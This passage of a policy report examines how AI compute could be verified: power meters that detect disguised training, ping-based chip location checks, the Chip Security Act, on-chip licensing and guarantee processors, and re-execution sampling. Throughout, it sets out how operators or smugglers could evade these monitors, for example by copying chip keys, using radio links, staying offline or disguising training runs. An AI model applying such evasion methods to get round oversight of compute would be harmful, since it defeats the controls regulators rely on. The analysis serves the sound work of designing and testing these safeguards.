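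Their own study, which is entirely simulated, concerns a meter on a whole facility. When the operator did not disguise training, the method detected at least 96% of it in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise they found escaped detection in up to 73% of such recordings, but over a full day the method caught at least 87% of disguised runs, with false alarms in 0.1% of honest ones. A buyer can get a suitable meter today, but the evidence that it detects training is at level 3.

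### What the levels leave out

NASA's definitions let the assessor decide what the "relevant environment" is. The assessor may include an operator who cheats, but isn't required to. The levels also don't measure several other things that a verifier needs. Four of the publications above cover them as follows.

| | Heim and colleagues | Ansari, hardware paper | Rahman and Tajdari | Kimpson and colleagues |
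|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to an opponent | Discussed | Discussed for three kinds of opponent | Tested on real chips | Tested in simulation |
| False alarms and misses | Accuracy figures from others | Accuracy figures from others; notes gaps | Measured | Estimated in simulation |
| Confidentiality | Discussed | Discussed | Argued, not tested | Not measured |
| Acceptance by both sides | Cloud providers and customers only | Discussed | Not assessed | The verifier's side only |
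| Manufacture at scale | Uses existing equipment | Rough estimates | Readings exist; their protection does not | Meters could be fitted to existing sites |

**Opponents.** A readiness rating means little unless it specifies who might try to defeat the technology. Ansari distinguishes companies that want to avoid costs or reporting, which would mostly attack software; well-funded groups outside government, which could also physically tamper with some chips; and states, whose laboratories can rewire a chip's circuits. Rewiring thousands of chips one at a time is impractical even for a state, so the greater danger is a back door added during design or manufacture. Protection against companies and non-government groups is good enough if evading the rule costs more than obeying it. Against a state, Ansari asks only that tampering leave traces an inspector can find later.

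Readiness also depends on the opponent's role. Ansari's sequel covers developers, companies that host models, users, and people who modify a model after its release. Fifteen of its 20 mechanisms use technology already in commercial production, but none is adequate against a state that hosts the model itself.

Good evidence of readiness against an opponent would therefore include what the opponent controls, how the mechanism performed against tricks its designers had not seen, and the resources needed to evade it. In small-scale experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, the one disguise that worked required 93–267% more compute to train an equally good model. If that held for large models, a run that normally takes 10^26 operations would need roughly 2 to 4 × 10^26 to stay hidden.

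An error rate is useful only if it applies to the decision it supports. The 3.1% in Rahman and Tajdari's study applies to 30-second stretches of readings. A chip that runs only inference produces 2,880 of those a day, so the classifier would wrongly flag it about 90 times. A regulator would have to combine the results from many stretches before acting, and would need the error rate of that combined test. That rate can't be calculated from the 3.1% alone, because a classifier that mislabels a job once will probably mislabel it again.

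Rahman and Tajdari argue that their readings protect secrets because they show only physical effects, never a model's weights or data. The old 95% figure is a reason for caution, because Weiss and colleagues used much the same readings, sampled more often, and could tell which well-known network a chip was training. A secret design would be harder to identify, but a developer could reasonably ask for a test of how much the readings reveal.

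Engineering tests cannot show whether both sides will accept a device. Ansari considers acceptance in only one rating, for technology that would let an authority disable chips remotely. Ansari rates this technology "requires R&D" on technical grounds but "speculative" on political ones, because countries that import chips would resist giving that power to the few countries that make them.

A prototype can work well and still be impossible to produce in the numbers a rule needs. GAO describes a separate ten-level scale, manufacturing readiness levels, for judging whether a factory can make a product reliably. The readings that Rahman and Tajdari used are available on every Nvidia chip of the past several generations. But protecting them from the chip's owner would probably require a hardware change, which chips already in data centres would not have.

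## Can regulators find out where AI chips are?

A regulator can establish a chip's rough location more easily than what it computes, because a chip that answers a message quickly must be near the sender. Learning what it computes requires protected readings that today's chips can't supply. The United States has the most immediate use for location checks. It has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have kept getting around the restrictions. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that smuggling was happening, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

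In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explained to Tavenner why the AI chip trade is hard to police. US companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories in other countries make them. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, any of whom can divert it. Tavenner cites one estimate, not CSET's own, that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, which would be enough for one or two of the leading supercomputers of early 2026. Such estimates extrapolate from the ten or so schemes that prosecutors and journalists have exposed, and nobody knows what share of all smuggling those schemes represent. The true total would be five times as large if 90% of smuggling is hidden as it would be if 50% is.

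### Measuring distance by delay

The method that most proposals favour is ping-based location verification, which works in four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds, and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and records how long the answer took.
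4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The conversion is

d ≤ v × t / 2,

where d is the distance, v the speed of the signal and t the round-trip time. The division by two is there because the signal travels out and back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 12 milliseconds puts the chip within 200 × 12 / 2 = 1,200 km. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip cannot be in mainland China or on the island of Hainan, the nearer of the two at almost 1,900 km. Several servers in different places give overlapping circles, and the chip must be inside all of them.

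The chip is usually much closer than the bound suggests. Suppose it is 600 km from the server, but the cable takes a winding route of 900 km. The round trip through the fibre then takes 9 milliseconds. If network equipment and signing add another 3, the server records 12 milliseconds, which shows only that the chip is within 1,200 km. Congestion widens the bound further, so a verifier would ping many times and keep the shortest delay.

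These errors all make the chip look farther away than it is. An owner can delay an answer but cannot make it arrive sooner than the signal can travel, and forwarding the challenge to a distant chip takes extra time. One exception is a radio link, because radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, about 50% faster than light in ordinary fibre. A verifier who suspects that a smuggler has built one should use the higher speed, which raises the bound in the example to 1,800 km. A measurement from Kuala Lumpur would still rule out Hainan. The method would not help in Hanoi, roughly 140 km from the Chinese border, because ruling out China would require an answer within 1.4 milliseconds even at fibre speed.

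The delay shows where the key is, which may not be where the chip is. A smuggler who copied the key out of a chip could load it onto a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur, which would answer every challenge promptly while the chip worked in Shenzhen. Keys therefore need enough protection that extracting one costs more than the smuggler earns on the chip. A flaw in the chip's built-in software (its firmware) would be worse than a laboratory attack on a single chip, because smugglers might be able to exploit it on every chip of that model at almost no extra cost.

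A smuggler can also keep the chip offline. The server's operator can then tell that the chip has stopped responding, but not whether it is in China, broken, or in a data centre that its owner keeps off the internet. A rule has to specify how long a chip may go without responding before someone investigates. Suppose a million chips are abroad, 1% of them have stopped responding for innocent reasons when that period ends, and smugglers have taken another thousand and kept them offline. The regulator would receive 11,000 reports, and one in eleven would involve a smuggled chip.

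### Other ways to locate a chip

| Method | What the regulator learns | How a smuggler could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | The chip was in the room that day | Bring the chip back before an announced visit, or move it afterwards |
| Company declaration | Where the buyer says the chip is | Lie |
| Monitoring software | Where the owner's system reports the chip to be | Switch the software off or alter its reports |
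| Satellite navigation (GPS) | A precise position, if the signal gets through | Broadcast a false signal |
| Ping | The chip's key is within a certain distance of a server | Copy the key or stay offline |

GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that pings are much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough to help enforce export controls.

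Nvidia announced its own monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Customers use it to watch how their chips perform across several data centres, and it can indicate which country the chips are in. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced wider export-control measures (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). One measure requires "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt Fleet Intelligence. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, the software can also track chips for US government audits.

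This is a quick way to get records from firms that intend to comply. It is less effective against a shell company that buys servers through a reseller and never installs the software. Nvidia would also be checking its own customers, and it would lose sales if it found many violations.

Locating a chip does not show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and the chips will still pass a location check. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), this kind of remote access is now one of the easiest ways for companies that cannot import the chips to use them. Rules against it depend on cloud providers knowing who their customers are.

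### What CSET found

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, is the most thorough assessment so far. It compared on-site, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation on four criteria: whether regulators can verify the result, how accurate it is, how well the method resists tampering, and whether regulators can repeat the check. Only on-site inspections and ping-based geolocation met all four. The other methods did not resist tampering well enough, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

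To compare pings with inspections, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Feldgoise told Tavenner that pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. That is a strong result given how many unknowns the comparison involves, but it comes from a model and not from actual detections. CSET also expects the advantage of pings to grow as the number of chips rises. It would reserve inspections for following up leads because an inspector, unlike a server, can find out why a chip has stopped responding.

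CSET describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS had earlier been more optimistic, estimating that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Chips already have the hardware to communicate, so the designer would only need to update their firmware, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. But to act on the results, a regulator would also have to pay people to investigate the chips that fail verification.

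CSET expects location verification to have a modest benefit. It would produce leads for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, and would force smugglers to spend money on evading it. Feldgoise thinks nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. CSET also warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

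CSET's advice on organisation addresses some of these problems. It recommends that one body keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, even after the chip has changed hands several times, and report any that are elsewhere. It also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, because chip companies would have a conflict of interest in checking their own buyers. CSET suggests letting companies choose their own method at first, so that industry can develop and test solutions, and having BIS decide later whether to prescribe one.

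### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, well before that advice appeared. The bill would require the most powerful AI chips to carry "chip security mechanisms" before export. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The bill's supporters said the technology existed. Hoefer (2025) replied the same month, in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, that the bill was not currently a viable solution.

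The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 had longer deadlines. The table uses the comparison of the two texts in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, by the blogger Rehman (2026).

| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
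| Commerce Department assesses stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
| Commerce Department requires stronger mechanisms | Mandatory | Optional, up to two years after the assessment |

The committee also limited what the Commerce Department could demand. The mechanism must allow reliable checks for diversion "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law takes effect. This is the opposite of a technology-forcing rule, which sets a standard that nobody can yet meet. Techniques that mature later fall under the assessment of stronger mechanisms, which might not lead to a requirement until four years after enactment.

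The text also accepts several kinds of mechanism, including periodic on-site audits and software, firmware or hardware features, and the Commerce Department chooses among them. It is hard to argue that compliance is impossible, since people can already count chips in a room. Because audits qualify, a company could also comply without any location technology. Rehman points out that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so a smuggler who was warned of an audit could return the chips before it.

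The text is stricter about chips that stop responding. If a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, companies would have a reasonable time for repairs and would then have to report the failure, so a smuggler could not avoid a report by unplugging the chip. But the duty covers only chips exported, re-exported or transferred abroad after the requirement begins, so it would do little about those already in China.

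The chip industry objected to the whole mandate. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's staff had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they had never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm this, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

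Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill. It is plausible, because Nvidia already sells software that can indicate which country a chip is in. But it is evidence only that the mandate is feasible. Nvidia's engineers could add pings to every chip within months and still not know how many smugglers would get around the pings.

Some of the resistance to the bill is about controls that might follow it. Nvidia has said it wants no "kill switches", or remote off-switches, in its chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, says the text cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that stops a chip working outside an approved area. That is true of this bill, but Newsroom America reports that Foster plans another in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. A system would verify the licence before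 the chip could connect.

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure has a much better chance as part of that bill than on its own. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on December 3, shortly before Jensen Huang's hearing. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), criticism of Nvidia's compliance with export controls had pushed lawmakers to back the package.

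House Republicans released the text of the defence bill on December 8. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill would require businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote on it that week. The bill would also require licences for remote access to AI chips. A few days earlier, Faisal had described the tracking measure as a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring. If the final law keeps that choice, the Commerce Department could accept a method that failed CSET's security criterion. If it also keeps the one-year deadline, the requirement would begin around the end of 2027.

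### A field trial with smugglers in it

Ansari's survey placed software that estimates a chip's location at readiness levels 4 to 6. The higher end seems right for buyers who cooperate, since timing a signal and checking a signature are routine. The evidence supports a rating closer to 4 when smugglers attack the keys. Timing signals alone would prove little between rival states.

Nobody has published a field trial of ping-based verification in which a red team, a group hired to defeat the system, tries to hide chips, although the CAIS Action Fund calls the method "proven technology". Such a trial would ping several thousand working chips for months to measure how often chips that nobody is hiding fail to respond. Meanwhile the red team would copy keys, build radio links and unplug machines. If it made 60 independent attempts and the system caught them all, the organisers could be 95% confident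 that the system misses fewer than 5% of such attempts, because 0.95^60 is just under 5%. The figure would not cover tricks that the red team had not thought of.

In an October 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary, Cotton (2025) called Malaysia "an excellent opportunity to test novel anti-diversion strategies", since smugglers already use it as a route and its government has begun to act against them. Malaysia would be an easy test of the distance measurement, though, because Kuala Lumpur is so far from China that even a loose bound is good enough. A trial would also need chips somewhere like Hanoi, where an extra millisecond can change the result.

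## Can a chip report or limit its own use?

A location check needs only a signature from the chip, but enforcing a rule on training requires a report of what the chip computed. Some proposals would also make the chip stop at a limit. In theory, a developer could prove facts about a training run without special hardware by using a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. IFP, an American think tank, considers such proofs to require far too much computation for AI so far. Most research therefore starts from security features that chip companies already sell to protect their customers' data.

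### Four building blocks

Secure boot allows a chip to start only with firmware that the manufacturer has signed with a private key. Rollback protection stores a version number in secure memory so that the owner cannot return to an older, signed version with a known flaw. Together they prove that the chip started with firmware the manufacturer approved, but not which programs the owner ran afterwards.

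A chip proves its identity by signing data with a secret key, as in a location check. Nvidia fuses such a key into each H100 at the factory, and a verifier checks the chip's signatures with the matching public key.

Attestation combines the two. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how the company EQTY Lab applies it to training:

1. The server's main processor and its AI chip use their built-in keys to sign a record of the software they started with.
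2. A temporary key, covered by the same record, signs all the code and data that the developer loads later.
3. An auditor receives the full logs, checks the signatures and compares the contents with what the developer declared.

Attestation provides evidence that a particular program ran on particular data on a particular machine. It doesn't cover the developer's other machines, or what the same machine did when nobody asked for a record. It helps with subgoal 1A, checking whether a declared model came from the declared run, but it helps with 2A only if the records have to cover all of every chip's time.

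Confidential computing keeps a computation private by running it in an isolated area called a trusted execution environment, according to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*. The hardware encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them, so even someone who controls the operating system cannot read them. An outsider needs attestation to verify this protection. With it, an evaluator could run a secret test on a secret model, and both sides could trust the score.

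The H100 has at least a basic form of all four features. In April 2025, however, Nvidia's confidential computing was an early release that worked only within a single server, and Nvidia did not claim it would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Nvidia had said it would extend the protection to groups of chips, so newer generations may do better, but Ansari still called scale the central limitation in April 2026. Researchers with physical access to commercial secure hardware have broken its protections. Petrie and Aarne think the existing features may still be good enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat them.

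### Three designs for a meter or a cap

| | Existing counters | Licence-checking blocks | Guarantee processor (FlexHEG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hardware | Little or none | 10,000 small circuits, about 0.5% of an H100 | A separate processor and a sealed enclosure |
| What it offers | A count of operations | A cap on operations between two licences | Checked claims about what a whole cluster computed |
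| Weak point | Firmware has access to the counters | No common physical shield, and any shared flaw affects every block | One processor and one enclosure to defeat |

The H100 already counts its floating-point operations, instructions and memory accesses, and measures its power use and the data it exchanges with other chips. Extra logic could compare the count with a licensed maximum. This is the cheapest design, but engineers built the counters for debugging, and anyone who gained control of the firmware might be able to alter their readings. Ansari would use the counters for domestic rules where cloud providers cooperate.

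Firmware can also limit a chip without counting anything. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes "offline licensing", in which a chip works only if it has an unused licence from a regulator. The chip needs secure boot, rollback protection and secure memory, all of which the H100 appears to have. Ansari describes a version in which an unlicensed chip runs at 1% of its normal performance, so a day's work would take more than three months. Intel already sells some processor features through similar licences.

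For better protection against physical attack, Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would spread thousands of independent "security blocks" over the chip. A regulator cannot reliably send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip, because its owner can keep it offline. Each block is therefore off by default and needs regular permission to work:

1. The block starts with an allowance of zero and generates a random number.
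2. The chip's owner passes the number to the regulator.
3. The regulator signs it, which creates a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. At zero, the block stops doing its share of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data, and the chip's results become useless.

The random number prevents an owner from using a licence twice. Even if a million chips, each with 10,000 blocks, used two licences per block every day for five years, the chance that a new 128-bit number would match any of the old ones would be only about 10^-25.

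Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie estimates that the whole block needs fewer than 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would add at most 400 million transistors to the H100's 80 billion. If 100,000 H100s had to renew their licences daily, they could perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations between renewals. By refusing to renew, a regulator could therefore stop a run before it exceeded a limit of 10^26 operations by more than 3.5%.

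But the allowance measures only the amount of work, so the same licence would cover training, inference or weather forecasting. Petrie leaves licences for particular models or workloads to future research.

An attacker would have to defeat thousands of separate circuit blocks without damaging the chip around them, whereas in most security problems finding one gap is enough. Petrie's main concern is a secret private project with a billion dollars trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips; a state would be a harder opponent. Having many blocks doesn't protect against a flaw they all share, and a faulty block could stop a legitimate customer's work.

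### The guarantee processor

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG, in which a small "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and everything outside it. An enclosure protects the chip and the processor from tampering. The processor can read the instructions and data that go in and out, compare them with a rule, and sign a statement such as "this model was trained with less than X total FLOP". The statement need not reveal the exact figure or anything else about the model.

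Many of these processors must work together to support a claim about a large training run, because any single chip appears to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. Each processor would encrypt and sign the data it sends to the others, along with a record of the computation that produced it. The records have to show which operations appear in more than one chip's history. If two chips start with copies of a model that took 10 units of compute, each adds one unit, and they merge the results, the total is 12 units. Adding up the two chips' histories would give 22, because the original 10 units would be counted twice.

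A guarantee processor that is closer to the AI chip sees more but has to keep up with more data. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of encrypting that traffic at about 75 operations per byte. For an H100, which can do about 2 × 10^15 simple operations per second, the cost is

share of computing power = 75 × bytes per second / (2 × 10^15).

Encrypting all traffic between the chip and its memory, at 3 terabytes per second, would take about 11% of the chip's computing power. Encrypting the fast links to neighbouring chips would take about 3%, and encrypting the slower connection to the wider network about 0.5%. Dedicated circuits could do this more efficiently. The size of the guarantee processor depends on how much it has to check. To repeat the work of one of the 192 main processing units in an Nvidia Blackwell chip, it would need about 1/192 of that chip's computing power.

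The network card is a promising place to put a mechanism that reports or limits a chip's use, because data-centre owners can replace the card without redesigning the AI chip, and Amazon already fits its own cards. A card would miss work that stays within one server unless it could also read the chips' memory.

A device that only reports its use needs just a tamper-evident enclosure, since an inspector who finds damage knows not to trust the chip's reports. If the device also limits future use, evidence of tampering isn't enough, because an owner who no longer cares about being caught could break the enclosure and keep using the chip. The enclosure would have to detect the intrusion and permanently disable the chip before the owner could bypass the limit.

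Even a perfect device could check only the computation. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches software for security flaws. The chip does the same work whether the user means to repair the flaws or exploit them.

### What exists in 2026

Researchers have built parts of these systems but not a complete one. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports a successful demonstration of an early FlexHEG prototype in November 2024, the same month that FlexHEG projects received about $4 million. Petrie and Aarne describe a prototype that measures a chip's power use in fine detail, so it monitors the chip from outside and does not yet control the path that data take into it.

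Work on the security features already on sale has gone further. The start-up Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, built a proof of concept that keeps a valuable model confidential while it runs on an untrusted party's hardware. Mithril and EQTY Lab have also worked on signed records of how a developer trained a model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) concludes that current hardware can already protect model weights, but that full governance features built into the chip are not yet available for most hardware.

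An owner who could copy or rewind a processor's protected state might use the same allowance twice, so a usage limit needs protection against both. The same paper describes two research systems that address this problem. TALOS ties each running program to a single identifier, which prevents cloning, and Keyfort adds reliable clocks and secure updates to protected areas on processors.

Counting operations on the chip under a regulator's control is less advanced. Ansari cites an assessment that found no working prototype.

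### The missing research

A rival state will not trust a security processor whose design is secret. Baker and colleagues therefore want open, thoroughly vetted designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper protection. Two open-source projects, OpenTitan and Caliptra, already offer designs for the small security processor that a chip uses to check everything else. A guarantee processor could use these designs without exposing the AI chip's trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting three processors from different manufacturers and acting only when at least two agree, though they warn that this gives a saboteur more places to interfere.

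Even if the hardware were open and attestation identified the code that ran, a developer could have written that code so that its real purpose is hard to recognise. Baker and colleagues list checking deliberately obscure code as an unsolved problem.

A back door added at the factory would not appear in the chip's published plans. To find such changes, Petrie proposes taking apart a random sample of finished chips and imaging their circuits. If 10,000 chips in a batch of a million were altered, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 1,000 were altered, inspectors would have to destroy about 3,000 chips for the same chance. The method also depends on inspectors recognising an altered chip, and Baker and colleagues consider comparing a scanned layout with the original design code an open research problem. Building the guarantee processor into the AI chip would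 make it harder to alter only a few chips, because the factory prints both from the same pattern.

A verifier who checks a signature against the manufacturer's list of public keys has to trust the manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own list, so that anyone can check the lists for differences.

Tamper protection may be the hardest part to establish between rivals. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), experts can examine a chip's firmware and logic after the fact, often with mathematical proofs, but physical defences are much less suited to such proofs. The paper predicts that rival states may have to design new protections together. In April 2025, IBM and Private Machines were selling four enclosed devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for security hardware,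 and nobody had publicly broken them. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best available enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

AI chips are also hard to seal. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the enclosure. Sealing a whole rack is easier than sealing each chip, but technicians need to open it when something fails. At the interruption rate Meta reported while training Llama 3, a rack of 72 chips would have a fault about once a month, although many faults would not require opening the rack. For chips already in use, Petrie and colleagues suggest starting with seals and cameras like those nuclear inspectors use.

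None of this can be used in data centres unless chip makers adopt it. Existing chips use secure boot, which runs only firmware the manufacturer has signed, so no regulator or university can add a meter without the company's help. Petrie and colleagues propose creating demand through export rules, government purchasing and security standards for data centres. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that buyers might accept a 1–2% increase in cost normally and 5% if regulation required it. Even if manufacturers agreed, new hardware would take years to design and come into wide use.

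### Signatures that must last for years

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies are moving their systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

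Unlike a website, a chip may not be able to change its cryptography through a software update. The US National Security Agency has warned that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust (the keys and circuits on which a device's other checks depend) may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, according to *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026). Owners may have to replace the equipment.

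The main design for Petrie's security blocks builds the regulator's public key and a signature method called ECDSA into the circuits, so nobody can change them later. Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the methods they had weakened, so it is unclear whether ECDSA is among them. If someone learned to forge ECDSA signatures, every block that relied on the method would accept false licences, however many blocks the chip had.

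Switching to one post-quantum method would not be enough, because that method could also turn out to be weak. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an AI-discovered attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though no system in use was affected. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) treats the ability to change algorithms as the real test of readiness. For a usage limit, that ability is also a risk, because whoever can install a new algorithm may be able to install a weaker one.

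Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block on the same chip. Some would use post-quantum signatures. Others would share a secret key with the regulator, which avoids public-key methods but gives an attacker a secret to steal. A third kind would use no cryptography. Each block of this third kind would store 10,000 secret bits that the regulator also knows, and would require 50 of them, chosen at random, before accepting a licence. After 100 monthly licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half the bits and would have to guess about 25 in each new request. At one guess per second, trying all 2^25 combinations would take about a year.

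Signed records of past training runs have the same problem, since someone could later forge a log with an old date. A verifier can reduce that risk by storing a fingerprint of each record when the developer makes it, because a record forged later would not match the fingerprint.

### Who could switch the chips off?

A government that could disable chips remotely might use that power against political opponents or trade rivals. A criminal or a hostile state that stole the licensing keys could unlock every chip. If the keys were destroyed, the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling compute would have "significant potential for abuse".

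Their main safeguard is to require approval from several major states before any rule changes. Baker and colleagues likewise suggest that several parties approve any enforcement action. Splitting the licensing key would also protect against theft, but it could let some parties block licences. If any k of n parties can issue a licence, a thief needs k keys, and n − k + 1 parties can block a licence by refusing to sign. If five states must agree unanimously, a single state could let every chip's licence expire. If any three of the five are enough, a thief would need three keys, and three states would have to refuse to block renewal. A chip that stops without a new licence therefore needs a different voting rule from one that keeps running until several states vote to restrict it.

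The other safeguard is to measure a chip's use without disabling the chip. Petrie and colleagues argue that verification alone would give states no new coercive power, and that determined states can already carry out comprehensive surveillance. Their first point is stronger than their second, because a cheap and universal meter could make surveillance easier even if it were already possible. FlexHEG is designed to limit this risk by releasing only the answer to an agreed question.

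A device that only measures a chip's use also removes the danger of a mass shutdown, provided its hardware contains no hidden way to stop the chip. It needs only a tamper-evident enclosure, and a false alarm leads to an inspection instead of shutting down a data centre. A domestic regulator loses little by relying on such a device, because it can order a company to stop. A state, however, could keep training after other states found out.

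## Can a data centre's declared work be checked by running part of it again?

A verifier who can't trust a chip's own reports can still check its work from outside through re-execution, which means running a few pieces of the data centre's declared work again. Given the same model, input and random numbers, a computer should produce nearly the same output each time, so the verifier can compare the new output with the original. Re-execution requires a reliable record of what the original chips produced and a safe place to repeat the work, but it doesn't require redesigned AI chips.

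### From record to verdict

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, sets out a scheme for rival states that would fit existing data centres. Re-execution schemes of this kind have five steps:

1. The prover keeps a full record of its work, including models, inputs, outputs, software settings and random seeds, and commits to it.
2. Network taps copy the data that actually pass through the cables and compute a hash of each batch. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change and that nobody can turn back into the data. The verifier receives only the hashes.
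3. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random, and the prover has to supply the records behind them.
4. A trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have secured, confirms that the records match the hashes and runs the work again.
5. The cluster compares the new results with the old ones and releases an answer in a format agreed in advance, such as "match" or "no match".

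The prover can't rewrite a record after step 2 without changing its hash, and doesn't yet know which records the verifier will pick.

| Stage | What the prover learns | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Every hash that goes to the verifier, from its own copy of the signal | The hashes and when they arrived |
| Random choice | Which records the verifier has picked | Nothing new |
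| Re-execution | The answer | The answer, but not the model, the data or the customers' requests |

In Cankaya's design, confidential data never leave the monitored site, even in encrypted form. Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. Nobody has yet built the whole system to test these targets.

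### How many pieces to check

If a share f of the segments is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one follows the same formula as for whistleblowers:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 5% of the declared work is false, 100 random checks have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one false item. If 1% is false, the chance falls to 63%, and the verifier needs 459 checks to reach 99%. A large data centre needs no more checks than a small one to catch the same false percentage, but that percentage represents more computing at a larger site. In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, 1% is 1,000 chips, enough for 10^24 FLOP in a month.

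The formula assumes that the prover cannot predict which segments will be checked and that a check never misses a false segment. If a check catches only half of the false segments it examines, 919 checks are needed instead of 459. The formula also does not account for false alarms. For a 99% chance of checking 459 honest segments without a false alarm, the test must wrongly flag at most about one honest segment in 46,000.

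Re-running work also checks only what is in the record. If a developer secretly trains a model on chips listed as idle, the check won't reveal it, because none of the submitted segments are false. The verifier needs separate evidence that the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), for example, used measurements of electrical current to detect hidden training.

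Cankaya argues that sampling can deter even a powerful state if it wants to keep its cheating secret, because it has to escape detection every time. But a mismatch alone doesn't prove fraud, since a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit could also cause it. A commenter on the forum version of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* pointed out that a cheater could keep its violations within the range of ordinary errors, so that a verifier used to false alarms would ignore them. Cankaya would resolve such cases through escalating investigations, but leaves the details open.

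### Why honest repeats disagree

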